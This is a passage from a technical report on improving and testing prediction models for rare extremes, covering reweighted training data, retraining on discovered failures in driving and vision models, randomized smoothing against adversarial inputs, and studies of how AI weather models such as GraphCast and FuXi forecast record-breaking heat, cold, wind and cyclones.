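The weights work only if the real frequency is known. It is 1% here, but nobody knows it for an invented scenario such as Hakim and Agrawal's altered hurricanes. To get the tail right, the model must also be able to forecast a small second peak around 8. A single normal curve with the correct mean (0.08) and standard deviation (1.29) gives only a 0.12% chance of exceeding 4, which is about eight times too low.

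### When the inputs give a clue

Usually the inputs help predict whether a stress day is coming. Suppose a weather pattern is 20 times as common before stress days as before ordinary ones. In the real mix, the odds of a stress day start at 1 to 99, and the pattern raises them to 20 to 99, a probability of 17%. A model trained on the 10% mix starts from odds of 1 to 9 and reaches 20 to 9, or 69%. The training mix multiplies the odds by 11 whatever the inputs are, so developers who know this can correct the forecasts by dividing the odds by 11 after training.

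The mix of ordinary and extreme cases in the training data matters much less if the inputs fully distinguish the two. A flexible model can learn one forecast for days at −20°C and another for mild days, and adding more cold days to the training data improves only the cold-day forecast.

How the developers chose the extra cases therefore matters. Adding every very cold day doesn't distort what the model learns about cold days. But if they added days because the forecast had missed badly, they may have included one ordinary Tuesday when demand jumped and left out 50 similar Tuesdays when it didn't. The model then learns to forecast jumps on Tuesdays. Discovered failures are prone to this problem because testers select them by their results.

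Medical researchers have found the same distortion. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* examined logistic regression, a simple method for estimating the probability of an event, after developers had rebalanced the training data to include a larger share of the rare outcome. The models became no better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and they strongly overestimated the risk, especially for rarer outcomes. If a model exaggerates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, doctors could send patients to specialised surgery too readily.

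Weights are also less dependable in large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affect a network early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can separate the training classes perfectly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained this mathematically: roughly, once a network gets every training case right, counting some cases more heavily changes it little. Some common training techniques partly restore the effect, though *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the amount depends on settings unrelated to the weights. Developers who use weights should therefore check calibration afterwards on data with the real mix of cases.

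Another option is to keep the same data and change the training score so that accuracy in the tail counts for more. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) tried this on two-day-ahead wind forecasts for the United Kingdom. The usual score compares the forecast probability of staying below each wind speed with what happened. The altered score counted only speeds above a high threshold. Forecasts of extreme winds improved and forecasts of moderate winds got worse, which the paper calls a body-tail trade-off. This may be partly because the models could output only a simple curve with few adjustable numbers, so fitting one part of it better meant fitting another part worse. The paper's remedies were to train on a blend of the two scores or to blend two separately trained models. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for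 Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) instead tuned how strongly the score favours the extremes.

### Turning one failure into a class of scenes

A model can learn to handle one failed case without correcting the cause of the failure. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) showed this with software that detects cars in images. Scenic is a programming language in which a tester describes a type of scene and the computer generates as many examples as needed. The images came from the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

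The detector had trained on 4,000 such images. In one test image it mistook a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle, for three. To find out why, Fremont and colleagues generated sets of 150 images that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest. They measured precision, the share of reported cars that were real. When they varied only the background, precision was still only 50.5%, so the background probably didn't cause the error. When they varied the car's model and colour, precision was 80.3%. Further tests suggested that the car's closeness to the camera and the viewing angle mattered too, and that among close cars the model made little difference.

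They then replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images, retrained the detector and tested it on 400 general scenes. Recall is the share of real cars that the detector found.

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| New scenes with a car close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| New scenes with a close car at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

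Training on copies of the failed image made the detector worse than not retraining it. Fremont and colleagues think it overfitted, learning the details of that one image. Training on the broad class of close cars helped most, and training on the narrower class with a fixed range of angles helped less, perhaps also because of overfitting.

The table gives one figure per version, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs. In another experiment, which repeated the training eight times, precision varied by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points. Luck may therefore explain part of the 4.5-point gain.

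In the other experiment, Fremont and colleagues replaced 5% of a different training set with images of overlapping cars, where one car partly hides another. Precision on overlapping cars rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, while precision on the original kind of image barely changed (72.9% to 73.1%). The number of training images stayed the same, so the gain came from their content.

*LoopTool* (2025) similarly reports that reusing failed cases unchanged often did little to help language models that operate other software, especially when the failures came from a systematic weakness. Its method therefore generates new cases that keep each failure's structure but vary its settings.

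### Failures go out of date

After a repair, the old list of failures no longer describes the model. The model may pass every case on it and still fail in new ways. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, therefore alternate between finding failures and repairing them. Their search draws conditions φ with a probability proportional to

p₀(φ) × exp(−[J* − J(φ)]₊)

Here p₀ is how likely the conditions are in ordinary use, J measures how badly the system performs in them, and J* is the value of J at which a run counts as a failure. If J is 2 below J*, the second factor is e⁻², or about 0.14. Above the threshold, that factor increases only slightly, so there is little benefit in replacing a likely failure with a worse but less likely one. Because the method samples conditions instead of searching for a single worst case, it also tends to find more varied failures.

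The repair step looks for system settings that are close to the original ones and perform well on the current failures. The search then looks for failures in the repaired system, and the cycle repeats. Both steps gradually increase their emphasis on failures, which makes them less likely to concentrate on one kind.

Dawson and colleagues tried retraining on discovered failures with a one-tenth-scale car that steers by camera and has to overtake other vehicles. They measured the failure rate on conditions drawn at random from ordinary use.

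| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated runs | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| 20 runs with the real car | 25% | 5% |

The simulated result is strong, but the evidence from the real car is weaker. Its failures fell from five to one, and a split at least this favourable would occur about 9% of the time if the repair had made no difference. The real car also failed far more often than the simulated one, both before and after the repair. Dawson and colleagues point out that the method can't find failures that the simulator leaves out, such as a loose cable.

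Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how much an up-to-date list of failures helps when retraining models that plan a car's path from camera images. The scenarios involved a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The original recordings contained no such events, so they inserted the pedestrian and vehicle into three-dimensional reconstructions of real streets. They sorted the scenarios by how long the car had before a collision and generated more training scenarios for the groups with higher failure rates.

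The table shows results for a model called ReCogDrive after equal amounts of training. The score is the share of paths it planned at key moments that avoided the pedestrian.

| How they divided the new scenarios | Collision-free |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 39.0% |
| Equally between groups | 69.1% |
| By failure rates measured once | 72.3% |
| By failure rates measured again after each round | 75.1% |

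Most of the improvement came from having such scenarios in the training data at all. Targeting the failures added about three points, and keeping the targets up to date added about three more. The test used only 200 scenarios from 20 streets, so these three-point gains are not very reliable.

### Gains that come from braking all the time

A car can avoid almost any pedestrian by driving very slowly everywhere. To detect this, Luo and colleagues paired every scenario with a harmless twin that had the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When they left the twins out of training, ReCogDrive's collision-free score rose from 75.1% to 94.4%. But its score for making progress in the harmless scenes fell from 0.669 to 0.224, and its score for braking in response to a pedestrian fell from 0.165 to 0.035. The model had apparently learned to brake whether or not a pedestrian was there.

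A developer who adds a day on which a cold front caused a surge in demand to the training data should also add days on which a similar front caused no surge. Otherwise the model may learn to forecast high demand every time a front arrives, the "fake safety" that Hong and Lee saw in electricity forecasts.

Even with the twins, the models learned only part of what the demonstrations taught. After five rounds, ReCogDrive's score for braking once the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.045 to 0.185. Most of its improvement came from slowing down before it reached the parked vehicle, which the demonstrations also taught. Slowing down early is sensible, but it won't help much when a pedestrian appears from somewhere unexpected. The repaired car in Dawson and colleagues' simulated highway test likewise became less aggressive and avoided a risky overtaking manoeuvre. Whether this is an acceptable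 repair depends on how much the owner needs the car to overtake.

### Forgetting the ordinary

Retraining can also make a model worse at what it already did well. When Luo and colleagues retrained ReCogDrive only on generated scenarios, its collision-free score on dangerous scenarios reached 79.6%, but its error on ordinary driving rose by 41.3%. When half of the training data came from the original recordings, the score was 76.7% and the ordinary error rose by only 4.3%. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), which presents a method for choosing adversarial examples, also reports that mixing in a moderate amount of original data improved results for all three versions tested.

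Training a model to fix one failure can also slow its learning on the next. Luo and colleagues next trained the models to stop at stop signs. Four rounds of training brought the share of correct stops to 66.7% when starting from the original ReCogDrive, but only to 35.8% when starting from the version already trained on pedestrians. The stop-sign training lowered the pedestrian score only slightly, from 76.5% to 73.3%.

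A model may also score better in tests without performing better in use. Another of their models, AutoVLA, raised its collision-free score from 26.1% to 57.9% in tests where it had to produce a plan at fixed points along a recorded drive. But when its plans controlled the simulated car, the share of runs with a pedestrian collision rose from 35.6% to 74.9%. In use, each decision changes what the model sees next, so it can drift into situations that its training did not cover. Luo and colleagues then trained it on situations that its own driving had led to, and the share fell to 12.3%.

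The versions ranked differently again when ReCogDrive was tested on a real van with a dummy pedestrian. The original model passed safely in one of five trials, the version after the first type of training in four, and the version with the extra simulated driving in two. Five trials are too few to settle which version is best, but the change in order is a reason to check the simulator's ranking.

### Keeping fresh scenarios back

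Retesting a model on the failures it trained on can miss its other failures, as Uesato and colleagues found with their humanoid. Before retraining, developers therefore need to set aside some scenarios to use only for testing.

They also have to decide how different those scenarios should be. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called ScenGE. A language model uses traffic rules and descriptions of common crashes to invent a threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck. The system then moves background traffic to block the car's view and its escape routes. Liu and colleagues trained a simulated driver on eight routes from each of eight traffic situations and tested it on the other two routes from each.

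The driver trained on ScenGE's scenarios crashed in 3.1% of the tests, compared with 4.3% to 21.6% for drivers trained on scenarios from five other methods. The results don't include the same driver without any such training, so they compare the methods but don't show how much the training itself helped. The tests also used new roads but the same eight situations as the training. They show that the driver learned more than the individual routes, but not how it would handle a new situation.

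Liu and colleagues also tested the retrained driver on 140 real recorded scenes they had picked for their hidden risks. Its path was 21.7% closer than the original driver's to the human driver's recorded path. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the retrained driver crashes less often.

Suppose testers of a demand model find the holiday error that ERCOT had during Winter Storm Elliott, and generate 100 versions of a cold Christmas. If they train on 80 and hold back 20, the model can pass by learning only about Christmas. A better test would hold back every version of some other holiday. In general, all variations on one storm, street or holiday should go in either the training set or the test set, not both.

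Scenarios also stop being fresh once developers use them to make choices. Suppose ten retrained versions of a model all have a true pass rate of 70%, and the developers run each on 200 held-back scenarios. If the results are independent, the best version will score about 75% by luck alone, and the developers will report an improvement that doesn't exist. Luo and colleagues dealt with this by using a development set to choose between versions and to measure failure rates for the next round, and a separate, sealed set for the final results. No street appeared in more than one of the training, development and sealed sets.

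A sealed test set allows a fair comparison of the model before and after retraining, but it can't reveal a weakness that retraining creates unless it happens to include a case that exposes it. Developers need to run a new failure search on the retrained model to look for such weaknesses. They also need a representative test to estimate the failure rate in use and check calibration.

### Does more varied data make a predictor sturdier?

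Developers who worry about overfitting to particular failures might instead train on a larger and more varied set of ordinary data. In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) trained each of four road traffic prediction models in three ways: on recordings of German roundabouts, on a larger and more varied dataset recorded mostly in the United States, and on the larger dataset followed briefly by the roundabout recordings. They then had every version forecast roundabout traffic, with and without an adversarial attack.

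The table gives the average error in metres for the best of six predicted paths, first without an attack and then with one that could shift a car's position by up to a metre. Schumann and colleagues designed this attack against the version of Wayformer trained only on roundabouts.

| Model | Roundabouts only | Larger dataset only | Larger dataset, then roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FJMP | 2.0 / 12.7 | 5.8 / 6.5 | 2.6 / 12.0 |
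| AutoBot | 1.6 / 14.5 | 5.0 / 9.3 | 1.9 / 12.3 |
| Wayformer | 1.4 / 10.2 | 3.2 / 8.3 | 1.3 / 9.6 |
| ADAPT | 1.7 / 1.8 | 3.1 / 3.2 | 1.8 / 1.9 |

The results for FJMP, AutoBot and Wayformer fit the idea that varied data helps. The versions trained without German roundabout data did worse in normal conditions but better under attack. ADAPT, by contrast, was robust whatever its training data, and training it on the larger dataset alone only made it less accurate. Even when the attack targeted ADAPT itself, its error rose by just 34%, while attacks on AutoBot and Wayformer multiplied their errors by more than seven. Schumann and colleagues attribute this to ADAPT's design, though they haven't identified which part of it is responsible.

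The evidence that varied data helps is weaker than it looks, because all the attacks targeted versions trained only on roundabouts. An attack generally works best on the model it targets and on similar ones, so the versions trained on the larger dataset may have faced an easier test. The versions in the last column also give reason for doubt. They had the most varied training data, since they trained on both datasets, but a short period of training on roundabouts made three of the four almost as fragile as the versions trained only on roundabouts.

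### Averaging over noisy inputs

Randomized smoothing is a defence that needs neither retraining nor a list of failures. The model makes its forecast several times, each time from a copy of the inputs with a little random noise added, and the final forecast is the average:

g(x) = (1/N) × Σ f(x + εᵢ)

Here f is the original model, x is the input, εᵢ is the noise in copy i, and N is the number of copies. An attack often depends on an exact combination of inputs at which the forecast changes sharply, and noise moves most of the copies away from it. If 3 of 20 copies are still off by 10 metres and the other 17 are off by 1 metre in the same direction, the average is off by 2.35 metres instead of 10.

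In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested this defense on two traffic predictors, ADAPT and Trajectron++, using 20 noisy copies of each input. They added noise to either a car's past positions or its controls, and used the resulting movements as the copies. The table shows each model's average error in metres before and after smoothing, with the type of noise that suited that model and the smallest amount they tried.

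| Model and setting | Noise added to | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, simulated left turns | Positions | 0.47 → 0.47 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | Positions | 0.12 → 0.34 | 6.34 → 2.71 |
| ADAPT, simulated left turns | Controls | 1.17 → 1.16 | 2.95 → 1.43 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | Controls | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

Smoothing reduced the error under attack in every row, though barely in the first. It usually did not increase the error in normal conditions, but on roundabouts it nearly tripled Trajectron++'s error in those conditions. The wrong settings can also increase the error under attack. With the largest amount of noise in the controls, Trajectron++'s error on roundabouts under the weakest attack rose from 5.0 to 10.6 metres. Developers therefore still need test scenarios to choose the settings, and fresh ones to check the choice.

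Retraining can also improve the defence. When Schumann and colleagues added noise to the controls during Trajectron++'s training as well as during forecasting, its error on roundabouts under the strongest attack fell to 1.1 metres, and its error without an attack was 0.38 metres. Training ADAPT with noise in the controls made its results worse.

Smoothing can't overfit to discovered failures because it doesn't use any. But it protects mainly against small changes to the inputs. If a demand model's training data includes no temperatures around −20°C, averaging its forecasts for −19.5°C and −20.5°C won't make up for the missing data on how people heat their homes in such weather. Smoothing also doesn't widen the forecast, since it averages the individual forecasts together. Schumann and colleagues suggest that disagreement among those forecasts might measure the model's uncertainty, but they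 leave that for future work.

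## What happened when AI weather models were tested on record-breaking events?

A model might forecast an event well even if its training data contain nothing like it, provided it has learned enough from milder cases about how the weather works. Physics-based models have an advantage because they solve equations of atmospheric motion, which apply equally to ordinary and record-breaking weather. AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather, so researchers doubted that their skill would carry over to unprecedented conditions. The resulting studies are the best-documented tests of prediction models on extreme events, and their conclusions changed considerably between May 2025 and October 2026.

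### Hiding the strong storms

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on real storms because invented ones have no recorded outcome. The researchers removed strong tropical cyclones from the model's training data and then had it forecast some of them.

The full training data were the ERA5 reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. To remove strong tropical cyclones, which have lower central pressure than weaker ones, Sun and colleagues cut every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This removed roughly Categories 3 to 5 on the five-category scale, and a quarter of all the data. As a control, they made another dataset by removing a quarter of the data at random while keeping the strong cyclones. Two more datasets each lacked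 the strong cyclones of one ocean basin.

The researchers trained FourCastNet five times on each of the five datasets, because training starts from random numbers, which makes the results vary. They then tested the 25 models on the 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though consistently somewhat too weak |
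| A quarter removed at random, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| No strong tropical cyclones | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa, and storms that were already strong weakened |
| No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Storms there strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa, but less accurately than with all the data |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | The same for storms there |

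The control rules out the smaller dataset as the cause of the failure. In ERA5, a Category 5 cyclone has a pressure below 970 hPa. When Hurricane Lee intensified in 2023, almost all the forecasts from models trained on strong cyclones showed its pressure falling that low, though about a day late. Every forecast from models trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days.

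Ordinary tests would have missed this, because the models trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of strong ones. A cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which aren't rare.

The training data still included storms outside the tropics, which often have pressures below 988 hPa, so unfamiliar numbers alone don't explain the failure. These storms get their energy differently from tropical cyclones, and their pressure is much less closely related to their wind speed. FourCastNet could generalize from tropical cyclones in one ocean to those in another, but not from storms outside the tropics to tropical cyclones.

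Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law that links wind and pressure in a cyclone. The forecasts broke this law near the centre, and the models trained on the full dataset were no better at obeying it than the models that failed. Making a model obey this law might therefore not help it forecast unseen storms.

The experiment covers one model and one type of weather. Each of the 25 training runs took about a week on four high-end chips, and newer models take much more computation to train. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in much the same way, but did not test any.

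### Dubai's rain

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, which averages over large areas, the peak around the city was 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest figure for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 mm.

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, had forecast the storm. GraphCast already forecast a peak of 41 mm eight days ahead, and 55 mm five days ahead. FuXi got the timing and place right but forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead, rising to 44 mm one day ahead.

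According to the paper, a model could forecast such an event through extrapolation, by extending patterns learned from weaker events, or through translocation, by learning from equally strong events of the same kind in other places. Dubai's rain came from a type of storm common outside the tropics, and the training data contained many such storms with at least as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.

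To check for extrapolation, Sun and colleagues looked at five of the wettest storms of this type in the Northern Hemisphere between 2020 and 2023, each of which brought at least 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. All five were within the range of the training data, where the wettest such storm brought 126 mm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Since GraphCast underestimated storms within its training range, it is unlikely to have extrapolated in Dubai.

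Spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, also causes some of this underestimation. It makes the models smooth out small areas of intense rain. FuXi smooths more at longer lead times (the time between a forecast and the event), which explains why its forecast for Dubai exceeded the old local maximum one day ahead but not five days ahead.

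The evidence for translocation in Dubai is indirect. Sun and colleagues showed that GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai responds to conditions across much of the globe, which suggests that the model could have learned from storms elsewhere. Proving this would require retraining GraphCast without those storms, which they considered too expensive.

A model can also fail on events that are unusual in ways other than strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, forecast the paths of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall. It did worse than those models on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

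### Hundreds of thousands of records

Studies of single events gave inconsistent results. AI models forecast the North American winter storm of February 2021 well, but did worse than a leading physics-based model on the Pacific Northwest heatwave that June. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, therefore tested every record they could find.

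The researchers divided the world into a grid and used ERA5 data to find each cell's records for heat, cold and wind between 1979 and 2017. They looked for cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. According to Physics World, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of independent events is much smaller, since one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

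Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models forecast ordinary weather better than HRES, but they underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much. Their errors were larger when the weather broke a record by a wider margin. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang said the models behaved "as if they had an implicit ceiling". Sebastian Engelke, another member of the team, told the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. The team's proposed remedies include adding simulated extremes to the training data.

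### The forecaster's dilemma

A growing error doesn't prove that there is a ceiling, because even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low if testers keep only the events that turned out extreme. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. An ideal forecast of the average balances the outcomes above it against those below it. Throwing away the low outcomes raises the average of the rest, while the forecast stays the same.

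For example, suppose the best possible forecast on many days is a normal distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. A forecaster who must give a single number and wants to be right on average says 41 °C every time.

| Days the tester keeps | Average actual temperature | Average error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.0 °C | 0 |
| Above 40 °C | 41.3 °C | −0.3 °C |
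| Above 42 °C | 42.5 °C | −1.5 °C |
| Above 43 °C | 43.4 °C | −2.4 °C |

The error grows steadily, as it would if the forecasts had a ceiling, even though no single number forecasts the average better. A worse forecaster would score better on the same test. Someone who always forecasts 43 °C is 2 °C too high on average, but only 0.5 °C too high on days above 42 °C. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster judged only on disasters does best by always predicting them.

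GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi were especially prone to this problem because their training favours a single forecast near the middle of the possible outcomes. HRES is a single run of a physics simulation, so it gives one possible outcome, which can be well above average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison isn't like for like. They found that on record-hot days HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts more than 80% of the time, and had a much smaller error than that average. Averaging therefore makes physics-based forecasts of records look worse too.

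AI models may also forecast too few records because their forecasts stay near the middle of the possible outcomes. When Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, FuXi forecast 1,096 wind records over land two days ahead and only 38 ten days ahead. ERA5 contained 2,676. Possible outcomes spread out as lead time increases, so a forecast near their middle becomes less extreme. A fixed limit on how extreme the forecasts could be would not change with lead time.

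*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrected for the difference between the two kinds of forecast by converting each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method and scoring the probabilities. GraphCast and FuXi were more informative about extremes than HRES in most settings, even at record levels. This shows that their forecasts contained the information, but users would have to do the conversion to benefit from it. The study also fitted the conversion to the same data that it used for scoring.

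### Scoring a whole forecast

A fairer test scores probabilistic forecasts on all days, including those without a record. The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and x is the actual temperature. The term 1(x ≤ z) equals 1 if the actual temperature was z or lower, and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the squared differences between F(z) and 1(x ≤ z) over every possible temperature z, so a lower score is better. For a point forecast, the score is the size of the error.

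The threshold-weighted version counts only the part of the integral above a chosen threshold u, such as the old record:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ from u to ∞ of [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz

For cold records, it counts the part below the threshold instead. Both versions are proper scores, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. The threshold-weighted version stays proper because the testers fix the threshold before they know the outcome.

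Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate the two scores with the forecast above, which has a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The old record is 40 °C, so the forecast gives an 84% chance of a new record. The table adds a second forecaster who is certain that the temperature will be exactly 40 °C, which would not beat the record.

| Actual temperature | CRPS of the first forecast | Threshold-weighted CRPS of the first forecast | Threshold-weighted CRPS of the second forecast |
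|---|---|---|---|
| 43 °C | 1.45 | 1.45 | 3.00 |
| 38 °C | 2.44 | 0.60 | 0 |

The threshold-weighted score penalises both missed records and false alarms. At 43 °C, nearly all of the first forecast's error lies above the old record, so ignoring the part below 40 °C changes its score by less than 0.01. The second forecast missed the record completely and scores much worse. At 38 °C, no record was set, and the first forecast receives a penalty of 0.60 for its false alarm. The penalty would be the same at 30 °C, because the score ignores how far below the record the temperature was.

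### Heat, cold and wind in 2022

In October 2026, three studies applied such scores to probabilistic AI models, which produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same period. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the old record, the ensemble gives a 20% chance of a new one. All three studies compared the AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI models on heat, cold and wind over land in 2022: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. They compared each grid cell with its own record for that calendar month between 1979 and 2021. They then raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps measured in standard deviations of the monthly extremes from year to year.

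The table shows how many of the four AI models had a better threshold-weighted CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble. "Deep" means two standard deviations beyond the old record.

| Type of record | 2 days ahead, at the old record | 2 days ahead, deep | 10 days ahead, at the old record | 10 days ahead, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cold | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Wind | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

At the old heat record, the AI models scored 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's ensemble two days ahead, but only 2% to 10% better ten days ahead. For deep heat records, their advantage was larger, at 55% to 62% two days ahead and 26% to 46% ten days ahead. The AI models did less well on wind. For deep wind records ten days ahead, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than ECMWF's ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better. GenCast-mini was worse on wind throughout, though this doesn't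 show how the full-sized GenCast would do.

The AI models' large advantage on deep heat records rests on only 28 cases in which a grid cell got that hot, some of which probably belong to the same heatwave. Two days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 18% worse than ECMWF's ensemble. Scoring only the events that occurred favours models that predict extremes too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Even so, the better overall score is not evidence of better forecasts when such heat arrives. The results for deep cold are stronger in this respect, because WeatherNext 2 roughly halved the average threshold-weighted error in the 203 cases that occurred.

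Wessel and colleagues looked only at heat in 2022, but on a much finer grid. They tested WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast up to five days ahead. They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble statistically corrected for its usual errors, since weather services rarely publish raw output. The table shows results for record-breaking heat, mostly three days ahead. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

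| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF's raw ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, 12 hours to 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The correction helped ECMWF's ensemble miss fewer records, partly by making its forecasts too wide. Only 0.72 records occurred for every one the corrected ensemble forecast, compared with 1.48 for the raw ensemble. The ratio for the two AI models was between 0.94 and 0.97, so the spread of their forecasts in the tail was close to right. When London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above every forecast in ECMWF's raw ensemble from 12 hours earlier, but the AI models still gave temperatures near it a substantial probability.

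Here too the AI models' advantage shrank with lead time, from about 30% at 12 hours to between 14% and 18% at five days. It also varied by region, and in Australia GenCast was only 1% to 2% better than ECMWF's raw ensemble at forecasting records.

### The paths and winds of 178 cyclones

The third study, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), covers 125 tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025, all of at least Category 1. The researchers turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and scored the forecast paths by how much probability lay around the storm's true position.

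In the 2025 test, WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of the storms that could be scored, and the operational GenCast beat it on 78%. In the earlier years, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the ensemble on 68%, and FourCastNet 3, a newer relative of the model that Sun and colleagues used, beat it on 58%.

The AI models were worse at forecasting cyclone strength. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while ECMWF's ensemble was within 10% on average. The AI models may have inherited this bias from ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds. Both had some later training on ECMWF's operational data, but their storms still resembled ERA5's more closely. The AI ensembles' spread was also poorly calibrated.

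Chalumeau and colleagues scored a storm only if each model detected it in at least ten of its forecasts at five or more lead times, which left 41 of the 53 storms from 2025. They also included only storms known to have formed, so the test doesn't penalise a model for forecasting cyclones that never appear. They acknowledge that in another benchmark, TCBench, a US physics-based ensemble predicted storm paths better than the AI ensembles tested. The two benchmarks used different models, seasons and scoring methods, so the AI lead that Chalumeau and colleagues found on cyclone paths isn't yet a general result.

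### When the yardstick changes the ranking

Weather stations don't cover every grid cell, so testers usually check forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather, such as ERA5 or the starting conditions of ECMWF's operational forecasts. These two often disagree about extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational data, but only 317,268 were in both.

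Van Velthoven and colleagues showed how much this matters by scoring the same forecasts against each. The table gives the root-mean-square error in °C of two-day forecasts, and both columns use the same heat records from 2020.

| Model | Error measured against ERA5 | Error measured against ECMWF's operational data |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
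| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES is the worst of the four in the first column and the best in the second. The AI models were trained on ERA5, while HRES starts from ECMWF's operational data, so each kind of model does better on the data it is closest to. The ranking also reverses for cases in which both HRES and an AI model forecast a heat record, so the forecaster's dilemma can't be the whole explanation. For wind records that occurred, however, HRES had the smallest error regardless of which dataset supplied the records or the true values.

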